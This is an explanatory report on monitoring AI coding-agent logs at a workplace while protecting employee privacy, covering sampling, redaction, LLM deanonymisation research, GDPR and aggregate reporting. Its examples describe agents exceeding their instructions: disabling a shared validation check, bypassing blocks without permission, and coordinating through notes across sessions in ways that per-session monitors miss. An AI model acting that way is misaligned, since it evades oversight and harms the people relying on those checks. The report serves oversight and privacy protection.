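The rule of three works only if reviewers recognise the incidents they open. People are bad at this when nearly everything they look at is normal. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When one image in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote made this worse, because when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the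 majority is even more likely to be wrong.

If the company's reviewers noticed only half the incidents in the logs they read, 300 logs with no incident found would count as only 150, and the upper bound on the incident rate would be 2% instead of 1%. The share they miss could be smaller than half, because agent logs are very different from cell images, or larger, because the company's incidents are much rarer than one in ten.

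Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. Cancer cases made up 20% of the images the users had to label. Users who also got feedback on practice images, half of them cancerous, missed fewer real cases but raised more false alarms. The example company could mix 30 practice records a week into the reviewers' queue, half of them containing an incident, and tell reviewers the answer after each one. This would take five hours a week and would not expose any employee's activity, because safety staff would write the records.

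Reviewers will also disagree about whether an agent exceeded its instructions. One disputed session in the ordinary group moves the estimate between 265 and 30, so a second reviewer should read every suspected incident without seeing the first verdict or the monitor's score. The company should also have two people read some of the apparently clean sessions. It should judge them by the sessions in which at least one of them saw a problem, not by how often they agree overall, because two reviewers who mark everything harmless agree every time.

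#### The incident is spread over several sessions

An agent might leave a note in one session that a second agent acts on in another, and both records might look normal on their own. If each session has a 0.6% chance of being selected, the chance of selecting both is about one in 28,000.

The software could instead draw whole tasks, each made up of an agent's run, the runs of its sub-agents, and any later sessions that changed the same files. If a task averaged five sessions, drawing 300 tasks would open 1,500 sessions, many of them from colleagues who had nothing to do with the first session. Reviewers would have less to read if the monitor read the linked sessions together and showed them only the steps that connect them. Because this relies on the monitor again, reviewers should also read a few linked sets in full each quarter.

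## Redacting and pseudonymising transcripts

The example company's reviewers open about 350 sessions a week, 300 from the random sample and about 50 that the monitor flagged. They can judge most of these without knowing who typed what. Before reviewers see a session, software can redact it (mask or remove parts of the text) and pseudonymise it (replace names with codes that only a key holder, here the legal department, can reverse).

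The monitor reads the original text, so the company has to redact and pseudonymise only the sessions that people will open. But the password scan covers all 50,000 sessions, because a stored password is dangerous even if nobody reviews the session.

### Ruth's session before and after

The table shows parts of Ruth's session as the gateway stored them and as a central reviewer would first see them.

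| Part of the record | Stored text | Reviewer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account and time | `rfeeney`, 23:40 | `PERSON-1`, evening |
| First instruction | "Third time I'm asking. Fix the customer import, I'm showing it to my director on Thursday." | "Fix the customer import." (Repeated request, with a deadline.) |
| Settings file | `/home/rfeeney/import/settings.toml` with `db_password = "tarnmullet58"` | `/home/PERSON-1/import/settings.toml` with `db_password = SECRET-1` |
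| Search result | `/shared/tmp/osprey_schedule.py`, with comments on the training method | `RESTRICTED-FILE-1`, contents withheld |
| Chain of thought | "This routine trains on the simplest examples first, so I could reuse its loader." | "(Summary of `RESTRICTED-FILE-1` withheld), so I could reuse its loader." |
| Error message | `Maeve Tully, m.tully@example.com, 8 Quay Lane` | `CUSTOMER-1, EMAIL-1, ADDRESS-1` |
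| Commit history | `Gareth Pugh, 9f3c1e7, add shared check` | `PERSON-2, COMMIT-1, add shared check` |
| Second instruction | "Skip Gareth's check. He's been useless since they moved him to Osprey, and we need this before the March launch." | "Skip `PERSON-2`'s check. (Remark about `PERSON-2` withheld.) We need this before `LAUNCH-1`." |
| Agent's edit | `/shared/lib/validate.py`: `enabled = False` | Unchanged |

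The reviewer can still see that Ruth asked the agent to skip a check and that the agent edited a file in the shared library. Producing this copy takes five steps.

#### Scan for passwords and keys

The password scan comes first because every later step gives more software or people access to the text. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of using agents' trajectories in code review, recommends the same for sensitive code.

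Many keys have a fixed format, such as a standard prefix followed by 40 characters, so a pattern rule can search for them. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 88% to 100% for such rules on items including access tokens, e-mail addresses and card numbers. The F1 score combines recall, the share of sensitive items that a tool finds, with precision, the share of items it flags that are sensitive.

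Ruth's database password has no standard format because somebody made it up, so a rule could find it only through the words `db_password` beside it. Trained models also depend on such clues. OpenAI released an open redaction model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026 and tested it on synthetic English sentences. It found 71% of secrets when a clue came just before them and 36% without one. On real code files, it found 96.5% of the text that belonged to credentials, but a quarter of what it marked was harmless.

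The company has an advantage over a general-purpose tool because it can search the logs for exact copies of the current passwords in its password manager. This search would still miss a token that an agent had split and disguised, as OpenAI's model did. Masking an exposed password doesn't make it safe again, so the security team should change every password the search finds.

#### Detect personal data

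Pattern rules find most e-mail addresses and phone numbers, but names and street addresses vary too much for fixed patterns. The company can find those with a trained entity recogniser, a small model that labels each word as part of a name, part of an address or neither. A large language model can follow written instructions about what counts as sensitive, and can also rewrite a passage.

Privacy Filter is an entity recogniser with eight categories, including names, addresses and secrets. OpenAI noted at release that the model can run on a laptop, so nobody has to send the text elsewhere for masking. On a large synthetic benchmark, OpenAI measured 98% recall and 94% precision.

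The filter scored much lower on other texts. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared it with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool that combines pattern rules with a name recogniser, and with GLiNER, a recogniser that searches for whatever categories the user lists. Uppala also tested GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model.

| Test text (F1, where 1 is perfect) | Presidio | GLiNER | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
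|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Customer support messages | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Medical questions | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Legal questions | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Uppala counted a match only when a tool marked exactly the right characters, so some failures are names that the tool only partly masked. Privacy Filter had an average score of 0.78 on e-mail addresses and 0.40 on people's names. On the medical questions, it found 82% of the personal data, but only about a third of its marks were correct.

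A redaction tool with 98% recall will often miss something in a long transcript. If a session contains 40 personal details and the tool has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, it will mask all 40 in only about 45% of such sessions (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45).

The company can improve these figures by training a tool on the kind of text in its logs. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 score, counted by word fragments, from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of the available examples from a set of medical and legal questions. Safety staff could write the training examples themselves, as they do for the reviewers' practice records.

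#### Replace names with consistent codes

If the software replaced every name with "PERSON", the reviewer couldn't tell whether the colleague whom Ruth mentioned was the one who wrote the check. Each person therefore needs one code throughout a session. The staff directory helps because it links "Gareth", `gpugh` and his work e-mail address to the same employee. Somebody still has to catch nicknames, initials and phrases such as "the new guy on Osprey".

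The codes should be random. If the software made them by running account names through a public formula, such as a standard hash function, a colleague could do the same with all 2,500 names and look for matches. The codes should also change with every session. If Ruth were `PERSON-1` all year, a reviewer could piece together her hours, projects and complaints, and recognising her in one session would identify her in all the others.

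#### Generalise project names

Software can use a list of code names to replace "Osprey" with "a restricted project" and "the March launch" with "a planned launch". If an agent reads a restricted file and then summarises a training method from it, a language model could compare each later step with the file and mark passages that describe the same method.

*RedAct* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that show customers a record of what an agent did. It removes the formulas, thresholds and workflows that a rival could reuse, and keeps the evidence an auditor needs. Dropping the whole record is simpler. *TrajLong* (2026), which prepared agent trajectories for training AI models, used a language model to look for confidential company projects and discarded every trajectory the model flagged. Losing a few records matters little in training data, but the same rule would have deleted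 Ruth's whole session, including the record of the incident.

#### Check by hand

Checking all 350 or so prepared sessions by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 59 hours a week. The company could instead check the 53 flagged sessions and one in ten of the random ones, which would take about 14 hours. The checker has to see the original session, so each check exposes it to one more person. Someone from the data-protection office would therefore be a better choice than another engineer.

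Ruth could do some of the redacting herself. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays people's coding sessions, lets participants read the redacted version of each chat before they agree to upload it. At the example company, Ruth couldn't refuse a review, but she could ask for more of a flagged session to be masked. This wouldn't work for random reads, because employees don't learn about those until the end of the quarter.

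Two checkers may disagree about what to mask. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. Participants masked 89% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any setting, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some masked nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any. The sensitivity of Ruth's remark about Gareth also depends on context, so the company needs written rules with examples.

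### Why agent logs are harder than prose

Brynjólfsson and colleagues also tested 35 redaction models on 200 documents, scoring each from 0 to 1 and deducting points for missed items and needless masks. Privacy Filter averaged 0.78 on academic documents, 0.62 on code, 0.40 on terminal sessions and 0.23 on system logs. The researchers generated the code, terminal and log samples with AI and had only 16 or 17 of each, so the exact figures may not carry over to real logs. The order is still what one would expect, and an agent's trajectory mixes all of these formats with prose.

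*TrajLong* lists kinds of identifier that are common in agents' records but rare in letters or reports, including personal file paths, internal web domains and the author fields in version control. Ruth's username appears in the path of every file in her home folder, so a command that copies one of those files would include it. Code comments often contain initials, such as "GP: don't remove this". If the software misses one of these identifiers, a reader could still work out who the person is, even if everything else is masked.

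Some identifiers don't look personal. The string `9f3c1e7` in Ruth's session identifies a commit, a saved change to the code. Any engineer with access to the shared code could look it up and find Gareth's name. They could also use the exact time of the agent's edit to find Ruth's session. The company has to mask both the string and the time, although general-purpose privacy tools aren't designed to.

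When a web address was broken over several lines, Privacy Filter marked two of the fragments as people's names. OpenAI warns that the filter may also mask harmless hashes and sample passwords that look like real ones.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, used Presidio to remove personal data from every user prompt and assistant response, and TruffleHog to remove credentials. The example company has to cover tool results too, because Ruth's password and the customer's address came from files and error messages.

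#### Personal style

Entity recognisers cannot mask a person's writing style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted on Reddit more than 500 times in a year.

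The models did this by recalling writing they had seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. If Ruth has published little, a model probably could not name her from one complaint. But a colleague with access to the company's chat archive could make the task easier by giving the model samples of everybody's writing, which the experiment did not do.

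A language model could reword Ruth's instructions to hide her style, but Desai and colleagues found that such rewriting helps only partially. It could also change the evidence. Ruth wrote "Skip Gareth's check" while asking about one job. If the model turned this into "Disable the shared check", the reviewer would conclude that she had authorised what the agent did. It is safer to have the model mark passages and ordinary software replace them, leaving every other word unchanged.

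### Naming people from scrubbed text

A reader can often work out who wrote a text from details that aren't names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) traces the recent work on this to Staab and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered over several messages. In 2025, Staab and colleagues used the same kind of inference to protect writers. One model tries to infer facts about the writer, and its guesses guide another round of rewriting the text.

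In December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and a second model with web search looked for the publications. It rated seven matches as very likely, and Li confirmed six by hand. Some were single-author dissertations, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

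Li told Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method for identifying larger numbers of people. A model extracts identifying details from a text, searches a database for similar profiles, compares the best candidates and rates its confidence in the match. Wen and Li report that the method identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same interviews.

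Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches they could verify. They couldn't tell how many people they had missed, because nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the correct matches. So they built a test with known answers, using 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to, had a model write an invented interview with each person, and then removed names and other direct identifiers.

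The five strongest of 15 model configurations named 47% to 48% of the 822 people. Three models named 15% to 28% without web search. To test defences, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified, so the identification rate before any defence is high by design. They altered the text in several ways and ran 12 configurations on each version.

| Treatment of the text | Average share identified | Share identified by the best model |
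|---|---|---|
| Names and direct identifiers already removed | 75% | 97% |
| Presidio also masks places, organisations and similar items | 62% | 85% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 46% | 66% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks masks the passages that helped | 35% | 56% |
| False details replace true ones | 34% | 57% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. It searches for fixed categories such as names and places, but the identifying clue was often an ordinary description of a job, a project and a period of time. The trained model removed about six times as much text, still under 3% of the total.

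Telling the attacking models to protect privacy lowered the average to 22%, but mostly by changing what they wrote. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, it had already found the name in its search.

These people had public web pages, and many engineers at Anthropic or the example company probably leave fewer traces online. But an employee's colleagues know things that aren't on the web, such as who gave a demonstration that Thursday, so the reviewer's copy of Ruth's first instruction leaves out the day and the director.

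The company could run Staab and colleagues' method on its own transcripts. A model on a closed server would receive a redacted session, the staff directory and the calendar, and try to name the employee. If it succeeded, the software would replace the details the model had used with more general ones and run the test again. The model's notes would contain names, so the company should delete them after each run.

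### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in law

The GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal data, because someone with the key can still attribute it to a person. It does not apply to anonymous data, which nobody could reasonably link to a person. If the redacted sessions were anonymous, the GDPR would not limit how long the company kept them or what it used them for.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft guidance on this boundary, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in July 2026. *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a note from the UK law firm Lewis Silkin, calls it the first major update in over a decade. The draft sets out two questions: does the information relate to a person, and could someone identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use? For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't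 have to be zero. The consultation ran until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

Whether pseudonymised data is personal can depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU body that deals with failing banks had passed pseudonymised comments to an outside firm. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that such data may be personal for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anybody. It held that the sender still had to tell the commenters who would receive their data, because the data was personal for the sender when it collected it. In *OC v Commission* (2024), which concerned a press release that didn't name its subject, the same court took into account what an investigative journalist could find out, since press releases go to journalists.

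The example company holds the key and the original sessions, so the redacted copies are personal data for the company and for the reviewers who work on its behalf. Destroying the key would not change that while the originals exist. Even if both were destroyed, Ruth's session might fail the first of the EDPB's three technical tests, which is whether the data contains a combination of details unique to one person. The other two are whether someone could link the data to another source, or infer something specific about a person from it. If the data fails any test, further analysis is needed to decide whether it is personal.

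The guidelines also list colleagues and rogue employees among the people who might identify someone. A contract clause that forbids reviewers from doing this can support technical measures but doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so the company shouldn't rely on a signed promise or tell staff that reviewers see "anonymous" logs. The EDPB says companies shouldn't use that word, or "de-identified", for data that still identifies people. The notice to staff could say "coded" and explain that the legal department can reverse the codes.

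### Mask everything or release one field at a time

Masking every name, path, address and project before review would hide the fact that makes Ruth's session an incident. The agent edited `/shared/lib/validate.py`, and the path shows that everybody shared the check. If `PATH-7` replaced the path, the reviewer would see an agent switch off a check after its user had asked it to skip one. OpenAI's model card warns that excess masking can remove context that a review or audit needs.

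The alternative is staged disclosure, in which the reviewer starts with the coded copy and requests hidden fields one at a time, giving a reason for each. Each label should also include the facts that a reviewer usually needs, so that most requests are unnecessary.

| Hidden field | What the label shows | When a reviewer might need the value | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or file path | Who uses the system and whether it is live | To check what the agent changed | The software, once the reviewer enters a reason |
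| Password | What it opens and where else it appears | Almost never | The security lead |
| Restricted file | That it belongs to a restricted project | To judge whether the agent misused it | A reviewer cleared for that project |
| Remark about a colleague | Whom it concerns, by code | If it might contain an instruction | The person who checked the session |
| Employee's name | Role in the session | Almost never, since the system can forward a question | The legal department |

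If each of the 53 flagged sessions has 40 hidden fields and the reviewer needs two, reviewers would see 106 original values a week instead of 2,120. They should need even fewer for the random sample, because most of those sessions are harmless.

Reviewers could also request fields one by one until they had uncovered the whole session. The software should count the requests and, after five, send the case to a second person, who would see the reasons already given and decide whether to open the full record.

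Fields that a reviewer doesn't know to ask for are harder to deal with. Suppose Ruth had written, "I never want to see Gareth's check again." A checker might hide this as a complaint about a colleague, although an agent could reasonably read it as permission to switch the check off permanently. Reviewers should therefore open every withheld remark by the session's owner before concluding that an agent exceeded its instructions.

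The company can measure how much evidence masking removes by using the 30 practice records reviewers already receive each week, half of which contain an incident. Software would show each record in full to some reviewers and in coded form to others. After 13 weeks, each version would have covered about 98 incidents, enough to detect a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 65% but not a drop of a few points. If reviewers catch fewer incidents in the coded copies, safety staff can check which fields the reviewers failed to request and leave those visible from the start.

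## Producing aggregate reports from logs that nobody reads

Masking and coding protect an employee when a reviewer opens a session, but many questions don't require anyone to open one. The manager studying productivity wants to know what staff use agents for, and safety staff may want to know whether agents have been getting around access restrictions more often since a new model arrived. Both can find out from an aggregate report, which contains only counts and descriptions of groups of sessions.

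The best-documented tool for producing such reports is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how customers use Claude. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) includes the tool's design, prompts and test results. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, its August 2026 post about a trial with outside researchers.

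### From conversations to named groups

A run starts with a sample of conversations. A small, cheap model reads each one and answers the same set of questions about it. Anthropic calls these questions facets. Some answers are a category or a number, such as the language or a concern score from 1 to 5. Others are a sentence or two, such as what the user wanted. The prompt for these written answers forbids names, places and all other proper nouns. For Ruth's session, the answer might be "The user asked for a repair to a job that imports customer records."

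A second model converts each open answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings, such as "repair a customer import" and "fix a failing data load," get similar lists.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the answers into *k* groups, or clusters. It places *k* centres among the points, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because someone running many fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without being noticed.

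Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. It needs both limits because one person can produce many conversations. The engineer at the example company who runs 40 agents a day produces 800 sessions in four weeks, and could fill a cluster of 50 sessions alone.

A stronger model names the remaining clusters. For each one, it receives 50 answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that it can identify what sets the cluster apart. It then writes a title of at most ten words and a two-sentence description. It receives only the short answers, never the conversations. Ruth's session might end up under "Repair failing data import jobs".

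Finally, another model scores each title and description for privacy. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group, and 5 means it contains no identifying detail. Clio removes clusters that score below 3 and arranges the rest in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with broad headings.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations of roughly 750 words each. Agent trajectories are much longer, so the example company would pay far more per session.

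### What Anthropic tested

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly.

They also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. This is a bad sign for agent logs, because a two-sentence answer about what Ruth wanted could be accurate without mentioning that the check was switched off, since she never asked for that.

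To measure privacy, they took 5,000 conversations and had the scoring model look for private information at each stage.

| Text | Share containing private information |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | About 10% |
| Short answers | About 1.5% |
| Cluster titles and descriptions | None found |

These figures come from the scoring model, so they leave out any private information it fails to recognise. The model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed that planting conversations in the data could make a local copy of Clio reveal medical details. Anthropic's figures had not measured this risk.

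An employer would need to change the scoring scale before using it. Clio accepts a score of 3, which means that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, but the example company has only 2,500 employees. The description "an engineer who maintains customer imports" fits many users of a public service but may fit only four people at the example company. The scoring model should therefore estimate how many employees fit a description.

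The scale also measures how far a text identifies people or organisations, and a trade secret may contain no such details. A cluster called "Train language models on the simplest examples first" would score 5 because it names nobody, but it reveals Osprey's method. The company could exclude every session with a restricted label from the clustering, including Ruth's, and ask only questions with a fixed set of answers about those sessions.

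### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic has also analysed its employees' logs this way. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
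| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Longest run of tool calls without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Transcripts that implement new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts for design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Staff were handing over harder tasks and intervening less. The two counts are fairly reliable because software can produce them, but the complexity score is a model's judgement. Anthropic gives "Troubleshoot Python module import errors" as an example of a task at the February level. The study compares shares of work, so it doesn't measure how much work staff did in total.

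Anthropic also split the August transcripts by named team. The Pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used 54.6% of its sessions to build new features, and much of that was running extra experiments. The Security team used 48.9% of its sessions to understand existing code. Non-technical employees used 51.5% of their sessions for debugging.

The only protection for employee privacy that Anthropic mentioned in the study was its "privacy-preserving analysis tool", presumably Clio. It didn't give a minimum group size or the number of people in each team, and didn't say how it had told staff about the analysis or whether they could object. It did warn that survey answers weren't anonymous and that employees might have exaggerated Claude's benefits.

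The published percentages probably harmed nobody, but readers couldn't tell whether any team was very small. A percentage for a team of six describes six people whom every colleague can name. Outsiders could also use the Pre-training figure to learn a little about the activity of a team whose work is commercially sensitive.

Later internal figures come closer to measuring performance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic published these figures only for the company as a whole, but software that can calculate a success rate for all staff can also calculate one for a single team or engineer. A minimum group size therefore protects employees only if it applies to every query, including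 managers' internal queries.

### Systems at other developers

Signals, OpenAI's counterpart to Clio, sorts messages into fixed categories. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, all from accounts generally managed by individuals rather than institutions. OpenAI strips personal details from the messages before its classifiers label them, and its researchers don't read the text. For areas smaller than a country, OpenAI publishes figures only "where privacy thresholds allow".

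Fixed categories allow comparisons from month to month, but they hide detail. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found OpenAI's "Seeking Information" category too broad to be informative on its own, because it covers both medical symptoms and celebrity trivia. The study therefore added open clustering, similar to Clio's.

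A report without names may still use data linked to individuals. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran classifiers, without human review, over the conversations of heavy users of its voice mode. It then used an identifier to match the results to each person's survey answers. An employer could match agent logs to appraisal records in the same way and still publish only averages.

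OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, classifies about 0.25% of prompts and keeps only the totals, according to *State of AI* (2026). Users opt in and get a discount for doing so. Employers couldn't easily copy this arrangement, because employees can seldom consent freely.

Clio's privacy depends heavily on models following the instruction to leave out private details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) designed *Urania* to guarantee privacy without relying on that. It adds random noise to the size of each cluster before applying the minimum cluster size, and its model writes each description from a list of common keywords instead of summaries. The result satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what the system publishes. The keywords probably convey less than Clio's descriptions. The protection is also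 weaker for heavy users if each conversation counts as a separate record, because one person's conversations can affect several clusters, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes.

### A monthly table on access restrictions

Suppose the example company's head of safety wants a monthly answer to the question "Did the agent work around an access restriction?" A model given that exact question would miss Ruth's session, because her agent switched off a validation check, which isn't an access restriction, and the Osprey file it opened was in an open folder. The company therefore broadens the question and splits it into three.

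| Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Did anything block the agent, such as a refused permission, a login, a network limit or an automated check? | Yes; nothing notable; can't tell |
| If so, what did it do next? | Stopped and told the user; asked for permission; took another route that the user had allowed; got past the block without permission; can't tell |
| Did its final message mention the block? | Yes; no; doesn't apply |

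Safety staff first test the questions on the practice records they write for reviewers, where they know the right answers. The model then answers the questions for all 200,000 sessions in a four-week month. The company requires each group to include at least 50 sessions and 25 employees, and rounds every figure to the nearest hundred. The numbers below are invented.

| What happened | Sessions | Employees | Published figure |
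|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing notable | 182,140 | 2,490 | 182,100 |
| Stopped and told the user | 9,385 | 1,720 | 9,400 |
| Asked for permission | 5,092 | 1,310 | 5,100 |
| Took another route that the user had allowed | 2,871 | 940 | 2,900 |
| Can't tell | 485 | 260 | 500 |
| Got past the block without permission | 27 | 24 | Below the minimum |

Without the rounding, anyone could subtract the other rows from 200,000 and find the missing 27. The rounded figures add up to exactly 200,000, so subtraction yields nothing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the same problem. If a report on 100 conversations lists frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%, the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. Such exposure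 is more likely inside a company, where colleagues already know a good deal about one another.

The table is useful to safety staff even with its last row hidden. If the "stopped and told the user" figure fell by a third after the company switched models, the staff would know to read more sessions in which something had blocked an agent.

Splitting the table by team would remove most of its rows. If the company had 100 teams of 25 people, a team's row would be kept only if all 25 members appeared in it, which would rarely happen outside "nothing notable". The restricted team could have its own version because it has 150 members and fixed answers about blocks can't describe a training method.

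A minimum group size also fails when everyone in a large group has something sensitive in common. A row showing that 30 people complained to an agent about their director would pass the rule, but if those 30 were the director's entire staff, it would expose them all. The company has to keep questions about such topics out of the report.

### Questions that invent problems

If a question requires the model to find a fault in every session, the model will report one every time. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. If the example company had asked "What did the agent do wrong?", it would have received 200,000 reported faults a month, nearly all trivial or imaginary.

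Anthropic recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations. Its study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined conversations in which Claude may weaken people's control over their own decisions, used a classifier to screen about 1.5 million interactions and kept 7.35% for closer analysis. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from customers, the model could label a session as having no clear goal, and it did so for 7.7% of them.

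The extra option doesn't help if the model misinterprets the question, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. Its outside partners tested their questions on public chats they could read, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic.

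The example company can check the model's answers more easily because its reviewers already read 300 random sessions a week. They can answer the same three questions as they read, before they see the model's answers. About 9% of sessions involve a block or an unclear answer, so a quarter's reading would provide roughly 350 of these harder cases to compare. The company can also check the model's answers against the gateway's records. For example, if the model reports that a refused permission stopped an agent, the gateway should have a record of the refusal. Anthropic did a similar check in the study of customers' sessions, where it compared the model's labels with automatic measurements. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changed lines.

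### Labels that sound worse than the sessions

Clio's prompt for naming clusters tells the model not to hesitate to name harmful subjects, and the prompt for broader headings adds that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This suits a search for abuse, where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, but it skews the descriptions toward harm. Anthropic found that Claude also tends to exaggerate when asked to describe harms. Claude may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

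One of the riskiest clusters in Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents was titled "Implement API key exfiltration backdoors disguised as legitimate development features". Anthropic believes many of the high-risk clusters were security tests, but it couldn't confirm this, partly because its privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data.

At the example company, a cluster of 60 sessions might contain 50 in which engineers switched off an alarm to test it and 10 in which someone was in a hurry. If the model titled the cluster "Disable safety checks to meet deadlines", a director would probably read that as an accusation against the engineers, who could not respond because the report names nobody. A member of the safety staff should therefore rewrite every title neutrally before the report leaves the team, using the fixed-answer counts as a guide.

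Cluster sizes are also unreliable as measurements. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so one title may cover unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If "Repair failing data import jobs" grew from 900 sessions to 1,200, people may not have changed how they worked. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to get a sense of what each category contains.

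The 94% accuracy figure can't resolve any of this, because Anthropic measured it on questions about topics. Anthropic warns against citing it for judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings. The question about access restrictions requires such a judgement, so the company has to measure accuracy on that question separately.

### Rare events and the minimum group size

Safety staff most need to see the 27 sessions missing from the monthly table. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding rare but serious behaviour, "such as a single example of extreme misuse". Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins found four incidents, and any sensible minimum group size would have kept them out of an aggregate report.

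The model's mistakes also affect whether the row appears, and a more accurate model can make it disappear. Suppose an agent gets past a block without permission in 10 sessions a month, and the model labels 7 of them correctly. If it also mislabels 0.01% of the harmless sessions, it adds about 20 false cases, and the report leaves out the row because the total of 27 is below the minimum. If it mislabels 0.1%, it adds about 200, and the company publishes a row of about 207 sessions, only 7 of them real.

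Clustering works better than random sampling when no single session looks wrong. Clio once grouped conversations from many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated operation and removed the accounts. At the example company, a cluster could reveal that 60 people's agents had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared folder. A random sample would be unlikely to show the connection.

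Clusters can also show where a monitor makes mistakes. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's concern scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. They found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If the example company found that its monitor kept flagging one harmless kind of database test, it could correct the monitor so that reviewers opened fewer innocent sessions.

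### A separate path for serious cases

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate single cases for safety, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and its staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This removes most of the protections that keep Clio's ordinary reports private, so Anthropic relies on access rules instead and lets only a small number of authorised employees see the results. It doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

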